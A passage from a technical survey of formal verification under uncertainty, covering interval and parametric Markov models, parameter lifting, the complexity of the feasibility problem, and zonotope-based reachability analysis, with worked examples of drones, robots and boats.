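- In U₁, each of x, y and z can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.
- In U₂, x is between 0.1 and 0.4, y must equal 2x, and z can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.
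- In U₃, x is between 0.1 and 0.4, y must equal 2x, and z must equal x.

For example, x = 0.3, y = 0.6 and z = 0.8 is allowed in U₁ and U₂ but not in U₃. U₁ is independent for every state and action. U₂ links the two actions in state 0, but the states remain independent of each other. U₃ links the states as well. All three sets are convex, and for convex sets the survey lists results by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues on the cost of evaluating a given policy and on the kind of policy that is best:

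| Independence | Example | Best policy | Cost of evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state and action | U₁ | One fixed action per state | Polynomial |
| Every state | U₂ | Random choice with fixed odds per state | Polynomial |
| None | U₃ | Random choice that may depend on the history | NP-hard |

These results apply to rewards that count for less the later they arrive, and to an opponent who can't change the probabilities during a run. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time solution method unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. U₃ is difficult because a value of x that hurts the system in state 0 also fixes z, and that value of z may help the system in state 2. The opponent has to weigh all the states together, so a procedure that treats them one at a time no longer finds the worst case.

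Random choices help when the actions are linked, as in U₂, because the opponent has to commit to one value for both. Likewise, in the valley, one wind affects both routes. Tossing a coin between them would not help if the opponent could pick the wind after seeing the result. In a similar example in the survey, the guaranteed reward is 55 if the opponent sees the action and 75 if not. Papers often don't state which case they assume.

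### A false alarm on the drone

An interval model of the drone in the street gives a range for the probability of each move towards the crash: 0.3 to 0.6 for the gust, 0.4 to 0.7 for the absence of a second gust, and 0.6 to 0.7 for the failed correction. Robust value iteration works back from the crash to find the worst-case crash probability, which is 0.7 once the drone is drifting towards the wall, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 after the first gust, and 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.294 at the start.

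The interval model's worst-case crash probability is 0.294, the same as the first section's figure for a p that can change during the flight. With p fixed, the worst case is 0.175. If the specification allows a crash probability of at most 0.2, every model with a fixed p meets it, but the interval check reports a violation. The check gives the same false alarm for every limit from 0.175 to just below 0.294. With a limit of 0.3 the check passes, and this result is valid because the interval model over-approximates the models with fixed p.

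Measuring p more precisely reduces the error. If p were known to lie between 0.36 and 0.44, the interval check would give 0.44 × 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.197, which is within the limit of 0.2. Splitting a wide range of p into narrow pieces and checking each one also reduces the error, without new measurements.

The crash probability of 0.294 is not always a false alarm. If the two gusts occur at different corners, and the probability at each corner lies separately between 0.3 and 0.6, then a drone that meets strong wind at the first corner and weak wind at the second does crash with probability 0.294. The interval model is wrong only when the engineers know that the two probabilities are related.

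In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) note that choosing the worst-case probabilities independently for each state of an MDP can give highly conservative results, while computing with general uncertainty sets is intractable. They propose a compromise called a factor model, in which a limited number of uncertain factors determine the probabilities in many states. The factors are independent, which keeps the computation efficient, while the probabilities in states that share a factor vary together.

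### Probabilities that change during a run

Volk and colleagues note that the two readings from the first section, in which probabilities either stay fixed or may change at every visit to a state, give the same results on an interval model as long as the number of steps has no limit. For the hovering drone, they agree because hitting the wall is always the worst outcome and landing always the best, so an opponent who may choose again each second makes the same choice every time.

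A deadline can change how the states rank by risk. Suppose a drone has three seconds of flight left, and only a crash within that time counts. Each second, it keeps hovering with probability 0.5, and otherwise a gust hits it from below or from the side. Each kind of gust has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and the two probabilities add up to 0.5. A gust from below always causes a crash two seconds later. A gust from the side causes a crash one second later with probability 0.5 and is otherwise harmless.

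In the first second, the opponent favors gusts from below, which still have time to cause a crash. In the next second, a gust from below would act too late, so the opponent favors gusts from the side. An opponent who can change the probabilities between seconds achieves a crash probability of 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, while one who must keep them the same achieves at most 0.475. Without the deadline, gusts from below are always more dangerous, and both opponents achieve 0.9.

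Deadlines also make the check slower. With exact probabilities, a Markov chain checker can repeatedly square the table of transition probabilities, so doubling the deadline adds only one multiplication. Puggelli and colleagues point out that this fails if the table may change at every step. The running time of their method grows in proportion to the deadline. They think the table should be allowed to change in their home network model, because the quality of a wireless channel varies over time.

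The two readings can also give different values when the robot can't observe its exact state. The best policy then depends on past observations, so the worst-case probabilities in a state may differ between visits. Suilen (2026), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses "stickiness" for how long the opponent's choices stay fixed. Two models that differ only in stickiness can have different values.

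For an autonomous vehicle, how fast the unknown probabilities vary affects an interval check only if the model includes a deadline or a poor sensor. The modeller must then either decide how fast they vary or accept the more cautious answer that comes from letting them change at every step.

### Longer requirements and several agents

A delivery drone may have to do more than reach a target once. It may have to return to its charging station repeatedly, or reach a position and stay there without getting stuck. Engineers write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing the order of events in a run. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) extends interval checking to all LTL requirements.

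Bahmani and colleagues find that it matters greatly whether a range includes zero. Suppose a robot leaves a corridor in any given second with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. It will eventually leave with probability 1, whatever the exact value. If the range is instead 0 to 0.3, the opponent can choose 0 and keep the robot in the corridor forever. They call a model "stable" if no possible transition has a range that includes zero. In a stable model, the opponent can't remove any transition, so the ordinary methods for MDPs identify the states in which success is certain or impossible. Robust value iteration can then solve the remaining reachability problem.

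This shortcut fails for unstable models. In one of their examples, the robot's probability of reaching a state where success is certain is at most 1/3, yet its best policy succeeds with probability 2/3. Under that policy, the opponent can keep the robot away from that state forever, but a run in which this happens also counts as a success.

They tested their method on stable models of a drone and a space shuttle under random disturbances. The largest drone model had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. The requirement to reach the target, stay there from some point on, and never get stuck was among those that took the most computation to check. The researchers note that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every transition in the data gets a positive probability. But if the model leaves out transitions that never occurred in the data, the family of models may lack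 the rare event that matters, much as the models of Schiaparelli's parachute lacked the pulsing canopy.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds a second agent, such as another aircraft, that acts at the same time as the first. If the two agents have directly opposed aims, the second agent and the opponent who picks the probabilities can be treated as one player, which leaves a two-player game. He and Parker built this into a version of PRISM. In their benchmarks, checking the interval models took less than twice as long as checking the exact ones, including for models with over 2 million states.

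Analysis is much harder when agents have different but not opposed aims. Analysts usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. With uncertain probabilities, the pair has to be an equilibrium for every model in the family. Such a pair may not exist, even if each model has an equilibrium. In a benchmark with 20,450 states, two robots try to reach their goals without colliding. Allowing each probability to vary by 0.01 lowered the sum of their success probabilities from 0.49 to 0.40 and raised the checking time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

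Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, study teams of agents that see only part of the system. They limit the agents' memory because the problem with unlimited memory is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case. They also compare how hard verification is under different descriptions of uncertainty, starting with the simple question of whether a reachability requirement holds for every allowed value. If each probability can deviate independently by a small amount, the check takes polynomial time. If transitions share a fixed number of parameters, the problem is in NP ∩ co-NP, a class which has no known general polynomial-time method. If the number of shared parameters is unlimited, they can only reduce the problem to deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers. For teams with limited memory and partial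 sight, independent deviations and a fixed number of shared parameters fall into the same, harder class, and an unlimited number of parameters is again more difficult.

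## Proofs for every value of shared parameters

The interval model raised a false alarm on the drone because it allowed p to be 0.6 in one state and 0.3 in the next. A parametric model prevents this because its transition probabilities are formulas over named parameters, such as p, 1−p or q, and each parameter has the same value wherever it appears. But the states are then no longer independent, so robust value iteration no longer finds the true worst case.

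### One formula for the whole family

In a Markov chain, the probability of reaching a given state is a function of the parameters, called the solution function. For the drone it is p(1−p)q. Loops make the function harder to work out. Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor. With probability x it reaches the lift door, and otherwise it gets stuck for good. At the door, it gets into the lift with probability 1−y, and otherwise people coming out push it back into the corridor. Jansen and colleagues use this four-state chain as an example, without the robot story.

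In 2004 Conrado Daws proposed computing solution functions by removing states one at a time. For the robot, this takes two steps:

1. Remove the door. Each route through it becomes a direct move from the corridor. The route into the lift has probability x(1−y), and the route back to the corridor has probability xy. Getting stuck still has probability 1−x.
2. Remove the loop from the corridor back to itself. The robot can't go round it forever, so each of the other two moves gets its share of the probability of leaving, which is 1−xy.

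The robot therefore gets into the lift with probability x(1−y)/(1−xy). With x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, this is 0.54/0.64, or 0.84. For the probability to be at least 0.75, x must be at least 3/(4−y). When y can be anything up to 0.4, any x of at least 0.834 is enough. This inequality covers infinitely many models, and a designer can also use it to work out how much crowding at the door the robot can tolerate.

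Removing states amounts to solving the chain's linear equations with parameters in place of numbers, and the resulting expressions can become long. Jansen and colleagues give a chain of n consecutive moves that succeed with probabilities 1−x₁, 1−x₂ and so on. Its solution function has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. This function is short if left as a product, but in general the growth is unavoidable. The time needed is exponential in the number of parameters and polynomial in the number of states.

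Tools can still compute functions of moderate size. For a version of the logic-gate circuit with about 300,000 states, the computation took around 90 seconds and produced 4,640 terms. For a network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters, it took about 400 seconds and produced 7.5 million terms. The order in which a tool removes the states makes a large difference, and tools choose it by rules of thumb. Once the function is computed, someone still has to show that it stays within the limit over the whole region, which took one line of algebra for the robot but is a hard problem for 7.5 million terms in 200 unknowns.

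MDPs add another difficulty because the best policy can change with the parameters. The solution function is then piecewise, with one piece for each part of the parameter region where a particular policy is best (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*). An exact method has to find all the pieces and their boundaries.

### Equations for a constraint solver

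It is also possible to skip the formula and give the equations to a constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. For the drone and a limit of 0.2, the question is whether there are numbers that satisfy all of these:

a = p·b
b = (1−p)·c
c = q
0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.6
0.6 ≤ q ≤ 0.7
a > 0.2

Here a is the crash probability at the start, b the crash probability after the first gust, and c the crash probability while the drone drifts towards the wall. The last line requires a to violate the limit. If the solver finds a solution, it has found a member of the family that fails. If it proves there is none, every member passes. If the limit is 0.17, p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 give a solution with a = 0.175.

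The answer is exact and covers the whole region. But the equations have one unknown for each state and one for each parameter, and they multiply these unknowns by each other, which quickly slows solvers down. Computing the solution function beforehand helps by removing the unknowns for the states, but Jansen and colleagues report that the approach still does not scale beyond a few parameters.

### How hard the problem is

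This difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from current solvers. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether any parameter value meets the specification, known as the feasibility problem, is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. Problems of this difficulty are called ETR-complete, after the existential theory of the reals. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but no known method is always fast.

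The proof turns polynomials into Markov chains. Take the question, adapted from an example by Jansen and colleagues, of whether −2x²y + y can reach 0.5 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Probabilities can't be negative, so the first step is to rewrite the polynomial without negative products:

−2x²y + y = 2(1−x)xy + 2(1−x)y + 2(1−y) + y − 2

Adding 2 to the polynomial and dividing by 8 gives a sum of four products with weights 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The first move of a chain can pick one of four branches with these probabilities and fail with the remaining probability of 1/8. Each branch has one move for each factor in its product, so the branch for (1−x)xy has three moves, with probabilities 1−x, x and y. The chain then reaches its goal with probability (polynomial + 2)/8, so the polynomial can reach 0.5 exactly when the chain can reach its goal with probability at least 2.5/8, or 0.3125.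 A fast method for parametric chains would therefore also give a fast method for polynomials.

The resulting chain has no loops, and each probability is a plain number, a parameter or one minus a parameter. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, a 2024 compendium, lists the problem as ETR-complete even when the chain has no loops and the limit is 1/2. Excluding the extreme parameter values at which some transitions disappear doesn't make the problem easier.

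A property holds for every parameter value exactly when no value violates it, so verification is the complement of feasibility for the negated property. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) accordingly describes verification over all values as complete for the complementary class, co-ETR. Interval chains, whose states don't share parameters, can be verified in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from several states sharing a parameter.

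The number of parameters affects the difficulty of the problem much more than the number of states. If the number of parameters is fixed in advance, Markov chains can be solved in polynomial time, and Junges, Katoen and colleagues showed that feasibility for MDPs is in NP. Whether MDPs with a fixed number of parameters can also be solved in polynomial time was still open according to the survey by Jansen and colleagues. In the worst case, a large model with two unknown failure rates is therefore much easier to solve than a small model with forty, but a particular model with many parameters can still be easy.

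### Parameter lifting

Most practical proofs over all values use parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*. It replaces one hard question with many easy ones:

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter. In the drone example, p in the first state and p in the second become separate unknowns, each with the range from 0.3 to 0.6. The family now contains extra models in which the copies differ, so it is an over-approximation.
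2. Let each state choose only between the lower and the upper limit of its copies. This turns the parametric chain into an ordinary MDP whose actions are "low" and "high".
3. Compute the highest and the lowest probability of reaching the bad state over all policies of this MDP, using a standard model checker.
4. If the highest probability is within the limit, the whole region passes. If the lowest is above the limit, the whole region fails. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the process for each part.

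Step 2 needs a justification because the worst p for the drone is 0.5, which is not at either end of the range. This can't happen once each state has its own copy of p. Quatmann and colleagues show that, for the formulas they allow, when all copies but one are fixed, the probability has the form f/(1−g), where f and g are linear in the remaining copy. Such a function only rises or only falls over the range, so an end of the range is always at least as bad as any value in between. The formulas must not contain powers of a parameter, such as x², but none of the standard benchmarks at the time contained any.

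For the drone, the first pass gives the interval model's bound of 0.294, which is above the limit of 0.2, so the check is inconclusive. Heck and colleagues then split the region at p = 0.4. For p from 0.3 to 0.4, the upper bound is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, which passes. For p from 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, so this part must be split again. Cutting it at 0.47 and 0.53 gives three pieces with bounds of 0.1974, 0.1966 and 0.1974, which all pass. These six checks prove that the limit holds for every p and q in the region. Cutting each undecided piece in half instead would have taken nine checks.

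The effort depends on how close the limit is to the true worst case, which is 0.175:

| Limit on the crash probability | Fewest pieces of the range of p |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.18 | 13 |
| 0.176 | 35 |
| 0.175 | no finite number |

Every member of the family meets the limit of 0.175, but lifting can never prove it, because each piece that contains p = 0.5 gets a bound slightly above 0.175. When the limit equals the true worst case, the splitting never ends. A designer who needs an answer near the boundary has to choose a slightly looser limit.

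One check can be enough if the limit is far enough above the true maximum. Jansen and colleagues give a five-state chain with a loop, in which one parameter ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and another, which appears in two states, ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Lifting gives an upper bound of 47/60, or about 0.783, on the probability of reaching the target, so it proves a limit of 0.8 without splitting the parameter ranges. The true maximum is 0.629, so a limit of 0.7 also holds, but proving it would require splitting.

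### What lifting can handle

Quatmann and colleagues tested lifting by giving the program one hour to divide the parameter space into passing and failing regions that covered at least 95% of it. Each parameter could take almost any value between 0 and 1. One model, a protocol for anonymous communication, had 45 million states and two parameters. It took 49 minutes, after a preliminary step merged equivalent states and shrank the model to 120 states. A circuit model with 866,000 states took 12 minutes without that step.

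The older method, as implemented in PRISM, ran out of time on nearly all the benchmarks. It also used an unsound shortcut, and its fastest configuration gave a wrong answer on several small models.

Adding parameters greatly increased the verification time for a model of a semi-autonomous vehicle. With 379 states, the program needed 162 regions and less than a second for two parameters, but 621,175 regions and about 16 minutes for four. A version with 1,850 states and four parameters did not finish within an hour, while one with 1.3 million states and two parameters finished in 27 minutes. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the links between states have little influence on the result.

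These tests were more demanding than a typical safety check. An engineer who knows each failure rate to within a few percent starts with a much smaller region and only needs to know whether all of it passes. But the model checking in step 3 used ordinary computer arithmetic and stopped at a precision of about one in a million. Quatmann and colleagues mention numerical instability as a known problem. A result close to the limit is therefore less certain than the word "proof" suggests, especially if the limit itself is one in a million.

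Much of the splitting would be necessary with any method. In a separate test, Quatmann and colleagues divided the parameter space into 625 equal regions and checked each one once. For the vehicle with four parameters, 59% of the regions got a definite answer. A check of the corners showed that another 35% contained both passing and failing values. About 5% remained undecided for other reasons, including the error that lifting introduces.

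When a region is mixed, meaning that some of its values pass and others fail, the result is a map of the passing and failing parts. A standard example simulates a six-sided die by tossing two coins repeatedly, with probabilities x and y of heads. The probability of throwing a two is x(1−x)(1−y)/(1−xy), which is 1/6 for fair coins. Suppose it has to be at least 0.15. Fair coins pass, but x = 0.45 and y = 0.55 gives 0.148, so the region where both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 is mixed. Junges and colleagues, in their 2019 account of the field, show a map of this example in which passing and failing rectangles cover 95% of all possible coins. The remaining 5% lies along the curved boundary, where rectangles never fit exactly. Programs that make such maps usually test a grid of single values first, then look for large rectangles in which all the tested values pass or all fail, and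 try to prove that the same result holds throughout each rectangle.

A constraint solver sometimes does better than lifting. On a self-stabilizing protocol with five processes, 33 states and a single parameter, lifting covered 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour, while the solver covered at least 99% within 15 seconds. Lifting loses a lot of information on this model because the parameter occurs in many states and lifting treats each occurrence as independent. On a small circuit model with two parameters, lifting did better than the solver.

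If raising a parameter always raises the probability of failure, or always lowers it, the worst case is at one end of the parameter's range, as with friction in the braking example, so the range doesn't need to be split. Deciding whether a parameter behaves this way is at least as hard as the feasibility problem, but quick tests on the structure of the model often settle it. Mertens and colleagues add a rule for concluding that the whole system behaves this way when each component does.

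### Decisions, deadlines and components

Lifting extends to MDPs. An imagined opponent then chooses between "low" and "high" while the robot chooses the action, so step 3 becomes a two-player game. If the robot wins on a region, it has one policy that works for every parameter value in it, even if it can't observe the parameters. If the region has been split, each piece may pass with a different policy, as with the two winds in the valley example, so the combined result shows only that each parameter value has some policy that works.

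The result is still useful for an operator who can measure the parameters before choosing a policy. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) makes this assumption in its definitions, so the policy may depend on the parameter values as well as on the state. One problem in the paper is to prove that, for every pair of parameter values in a region, a process that starts between 2 and 3 reaches the interval from 90 to 150 with probability at least 0.9.

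Deadlines in continuous time require another approximation. Van de Glind and colleagues divide time into short steps, allow at most one random event per step, and apply lifting to the resulting parametric MDP. The error grows with the event rate, so it has to be bounded for the highest rate in the region. With an average of one event per second and a deadline of ten seconds, steps of 0.01 seconds leave an error of up to 0.048. Reducing it to 0.005 takes steps of 0.001 seconds, so the analysis has to cover 10,000 steps. This is why the division into steps took up most of the computing time in their experiments.

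Mertens and colleagues address models that are too large because they combine several components. In their example, a sender passes messages to a receiver through an unreliable channel. One first proves that, for every parameter value in the region, the sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. One then proves that, if this holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and that, if the channel does this, the message arrives with probability at least 0.7. Their rules then guarantee that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7 for every value in the region, without anyone having to build the combined model. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much time the rules save on real systems.

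### Merging repeated parameters

Lifting wastes most of its computation on the differences between copies of a parameter. The "big-step" transformation by Heck and colleagues removes many of these copies before the check starts. It finds a loop-free part of the chain where all moves depend on one parameter, and replaces these moves with a single jump whose probability is a polynomial in that parameter.

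In the drone example, the first gust and the absence of a second one merge into a jump with probability p(1−p). For p from 0.3 to 0.6, this polynomial lies between 0.21 and 0.25. The upper bound on the crash probability is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which equals the true worst case. One check, instead of six, proves the limit of 0.2. It also proves a limit of 0.176, for which ordinary lifting needs at least 35 pieces.

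The original form of lifting can't use this jump. At the two ends of the range, p(1−p) is 0.21 and 0.24, so choosing between the ends would miss the maximum of 0.25 and could lead to approving an unsafe system. Heck and colleagues therefore also generalized lifting to compute the full range of each transition's formula over the region and then run the interval check from the previous section.

The transformation can also move a shared parameter ahead of an ordinary random choice. Suppose the drone operator tosses a coin to choose between the two routes across the valley, and the wind is then southerly with unknown probability w. The coin makes the success probability 0.775 whatever the wind. But ordinary lifting gives each route its own copy of w, so the opponent can choose the bad wind for each, and the guarantee drops to 0.6. Putting the wind before the coin toss in the model leaves only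 one copy of w, and the check gives 0.775. The order doesn't affect the real success probability, because the coin and the wind are independent.

Heck and colleagues don't merge everything, because that would produce the solution function again, with its exponential size. They also never swap the order of two different parameters, since this can make the bounds worse. In one of their small examples, the same model has bounds of 0.33 and 0.55 with one order and 0.22 and 0.66 with the other.

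Generalized lifting also removes several other restrictions. A region may contain values at which a transition disappears. It may also contain combinations of values that do not form valid probabilities, which the check ignores. A state may have many parameters. The original method has to list every combination of low and high parameter values. In a test with a single random choice, it took 126 seconds for 23 outcomes and ran out of memory at 24. The generalized method took less than a second for each number of outcomes up to 32.

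The researchers tested the transformation on benchmarks that needed at least one split and that at least one version of the method could solve within an hour. They first searched for the worst value in the region by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the result worse. They then used the program to try to prove that no value in the region was worse by more than a small margin, which was 0.00001 in the hardest cases. With the transformation, the program solved one benchmark with 100 parameters in less than two seconds using a single region, while without it the program timed out on a version with five parameters. The transformation never increased the number of regions, but on some regions of the circuit model it took longer than the splitting it saved.

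The result for 100 parameters may not carry over to other problems with that many parameters, because in that benchmark the transformation could reorder the parameters so that hardly any of the copies mattered. The benchmark selection also excluded any problem that neither version could solve, so the results don't show how common such problems are.

Without the transformation, the generalized method took 1.46 times as long as the original on average (median 1.37), because each round of the interval check takes a little longer than a round on an MDP. The gains on problems that both methods accept therefore come from the transformation, which requires the generalized method.

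Parameters that take only the values 0 and 1 can represent design choices. In a model of a power management controller, 16 such parameters described the controller's structure, giving 65,536 possible designs. Two ordinary parameters gave the probability that the system starts sending packets, from 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability that it continues, from 0.7 to 0.9. The generalized method proved the requirement for all designs and all values in 0.62 seconds with 128 regions. Checking the designs one by one took 698.51 seconds. Most of the time saving came from 90 of the 128 regions, which each settled several designs at once.

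### Searching for one value

Feasibility and verification are complementary problems in theory, but programs can search for a single suitable value in much larger models than they can verify for every value, because a good guess is enough. Simple search methods that try many values and move towards the better ones can handle millions of states, but they become inefficient beyond roughly ten parameters.

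Jansen and colleagues describe a method that can handle much larger models, with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. It starts from a guess and replaces the products of unknowns in the equations with linear approximations that are accurate near that guess. This gives a linear optimization problem, which computers solve quickly. A model checker then tests the new parameter values on the original model. If they are an improvement, the next round starts from them; otherwise, the program tries again, allowing only smaller changes. Without the model checker, the method is several orders of magnitude slower and its answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

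In one application, a satellite had to avoid collisions with probability at least 0.995, although its controller received only partial observations. At each observation, it could stay on its trajectory or switch to a nearby one. The parameters were the controller's probabilities of choosing each option, so finding suitable values meant designing the controller. For a controller without memory, the model had about 6,000 states and the search took about 20 seconds. Adding some memory increased the model to 288,000 states and the search time to about five minutes, but made the trajectories about half as long on average.

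For parameters that the environment controls, the same programs can search for a value that breaks the requirement. Finding one proves that the requirement can fail, but a failed search doesn't prove that it always holds, because the search may have stopped at a value that is only the worst among nearby values. Heck and colleagues therefore combined gradient descent with lifting. The search shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the value it found, and lifting shows that it is hardly any worse. With thousands of parameters, usually only the search is feasible. The alternative is to sample parameter values at random, which, as Chi and colleagues note, gives only a statistical guarantee.

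## Proofs for continuous motion with uncertain physical parameters

Parameter lifting needs a model with finitely many states. Masses, friction coefficients and drag coefficients usually appear in differential equations, whose state can take infinitely many values. The usual proof starts with the set of allowed initial states, computes an over-approximation of the set reachable a short time later, and repeats this until the time limit, checking each set for unsafe states.

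The braking car example didn't require this, because friction only subtracts from the car's speed. Many physical parameters instead multiply a part of the state that is itself uncertain, as a drag coefficient multiplies speed, and much of the difficulty comes from that product.

### Moving a set forward by one step

Most programs need a kind of set that is easy to store and move, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is defined by a center c and a list of directions g₁, g₂, …. It contains every point c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where each factor β can be anything from −1 to 1. With two directions in the plane it is a parallelogram, and more directions give it more sides. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, but a zonotope describes it with one center and ten directions.

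To apply a matrix to a zonotope, a program multiplies the center and each direction by the matrix. To add a second zonotope, such as the set of possible disturbances, it adds the centers and joins the two lists of directions.

An uncertain matrix takes more work. Suppose an unmanned boat cuts its engine. In a simple model, it moves for one second at its old speed and then keeps a share a of that speed:

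new position = position + speed
new speed = a × speed

The share depends on the load and lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so a = 0.8 + 0.1ρ, where ρ is between −1 and 1. The boat starts at position 0 ± 1 m with a speed of 10 ± 1 m/s. This is a zonotope with center (0, 10) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One step goes as follows:

1. With a = 0.8, the center moves to (10, 8) and the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 0.8). The last one slants because a faster boat also gets further.
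2. The uncertain part, 0.1ρ, multiplies the central speed of 10. This adds the direction (0, 1), with ρ as its factor.
3. The uncertain part also multiplies the deviation β from the central speed. This gives (0, 0.1) with the factor ρβ. The product lies between −1 and 1, so the program replaces it with a new, independent factor.

The new zonotope allows speeds from 6.1 to 9.9 m/s, but the slowest boat in the family has a speed of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 m/s. The difference comes from the last step, because the zonotope lets the new factor be −1 when ρ and β are both −1, although their product is then 1. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, point out that zonotopes cannot represent such products exactly, so the error accumulates from step to step.

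The list of directions also grows. With one uncertain parameter, h directions can become 2h + 1 in a single step, so two directions can become 3,071 after ten steps. Programs therefore keep replacing the list with a shorter one that spans a slightly larger set. The simplest way is to put a box around some of the directions, usually the short ones. If the motion rotates the set, each step puts a new box around a tilted box, and the computed set grows even when the true set does not, which is called the wrapping effect. Another way is to drop some directions and lengthen the remaining ones to make up for them.

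In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) choose between boxing and lengthening for each direction separately, according to how the next step will stretch the result. In almost all of the eleven nonlinear systems they tested, their sets were tighter than those from the best of four standard methods, and the computation took about 10% longer on average. Some runs with a standard method failed because the set grew out of control.

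Real motion is continuous, so a proof must account for two more errors. The exact solution over a time step multiplies the state by an infinite sum of matrix powers, so programs compute the first few terms and add a bound on the rest. The system could also reach an unsafe state between two time points. Programs therefore take the convex hull of the sets of reachable states at the start and end of the step (the smallest convex set containing both) and enlarge it to allow for curved paths. *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2007) applied this approach to linear systems whose matrix entries are known only to lie in ranges. The method handled up to 100 state dimensions within a few seconds.

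### A parameter that keeps its value

Suppose a drone has drifted 1 m to the right of its planned line. Each second, the autopilot multiplies the offset x by a factor a:

x(k+1) = a · x(k), with x(0) = 1

The weight of the payload determines a, which can be anything from −0.5 to 1. If a is 0, the drone returns exactly to the line, and if a is 1, it gets no closer. If a is −0.5, it overshoots and ends up half as far away on the other side. After two seconds the drone flies through a gate whose left post is 0.25 m to the left of the line.

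The payload doesn't change in flight, so the offset at the gate is a², which lies between 0 and 1, and the drone can't hit the left post. If a could change from one second to the next, it could be −0.5 first and 1 afterwards, and the offset would be −0.5. A method that allows a to change therefore reports a collision that can't happen. (After one second, the offset can be −0.5 even with a fixed a. This does no harm because there is no post there.)

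Zonotopes do worse still. Written as in the boat example, a is 0.25 + 0.75ρ, and so is the offset after one second. For the second step, the program multiplies the two expressions, but it has forgotten that both contain the same ρ. It also replaces the product of the two factors with an independent one. The results are:

| | Offset at the gate |
|---|---|
| True range if a is fixed | 0 to 1 |
| True range if a can change each second | −0.5 to 1 |
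| Range of the zonotope | −0.875 to 1 |

Huang and colleagues solve this with polynomial zonotopes, sets whose formulas may also contain products and powers of the factors. Each factor carries an identifier, a number that says which unknown it stands for. When the program multiplies the matrix by the set, it looks for identifiers that occur in both and combines them. At the gate, it finds the same ρ twice and gets

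x(2) = 0.0625 + 0.375ρ + 0.5625ρ²

This is exactly a², so it lies between 0 and 1. If the parameter can change, the program gives the factor a new identifier at every step to break the link.

The method moves some of the difficulty from computing the set to checking it, which requires finding the lowest value of the polynomial. A program that lets ρ² be anything from 0 to 1, regardless of ρ, gets a lowest offset of −0.31 and reports a collision. If it splits the range of ρ in half and checks each half separately, it gets −0.08, which clears the post. With many factors, the number of pieces can become very large. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that checking whether a polynomial zonotope touches another set is NP-complete in general. For a car whose turning rate can change, their program computed the final set in 4 seconds, but drawing it by splitting took about two hours and produced only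 a rough outline.

They compared their method with CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis that used ordinary zonotopes in these tests. For the car with a fixed but unknown turning rate, both took about a fifth of a second to cover two seconds of driving. The polynomial set followed the curved shape of the true one, while the zonotope included a large area that the car can't reach. The other test used a nine-variable model of a platoon of four vehicles that must keep a safe distance even if they lose radio contact. The polynomial method took 9 seconds and CORA took 15, and the polynomial sets were much tighter. They had changed this benchmark to keep the uncertain parameters constant, which suits their method.

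### Nonlinear motion

Drag on a fast boat grows roughly with the square of its speed, so no linear model describes its motion exactly. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) replaces the equations with linear ones near the current set of reachable states, bounds the linearization error, and treats that error as an additional disturbance.

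Say the boat slows down at a rate of k·v², where v is the speed and k is between 0.02 and 0.03 per meter. Around a speed of 10 m/s, this can be written as

k·v² = 100k + 20k·(v − 10) + k·(v − 10)²

The first two terms are linear in v, and the last is the error of the linear model. This error is at most 0.03 m/s² if the speed is between 9 and 11 m/s. From ranges for 100k, 20k and the error, the program calculates that the boat slows down at between 1.37 and 3.63 m/s². The true range is 1.62 to 3.63 m/s². The calculated range is too wide mostly because the program treats 100k and 20k as unrelated.

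The error grows with the square of the set's width. For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s, it can reach 0.75 m/s², a quarter of the largest deceleration at 10 m/s. Splitting this range in half reduces the maximum error to 0.19 m/s² in each half.

A bound on the error has to hold for all states that the system can reach during the next time step, but those states depend on the error. Althoff and colleagues get round this with a guess and a check:

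1. Linearize the equations near the center of the states expected during the step, and compute the reachable set without the error.
2. Enlarge this set by an allowance, whose size follows from a limit that the user has set on how fast the error may widen the set.
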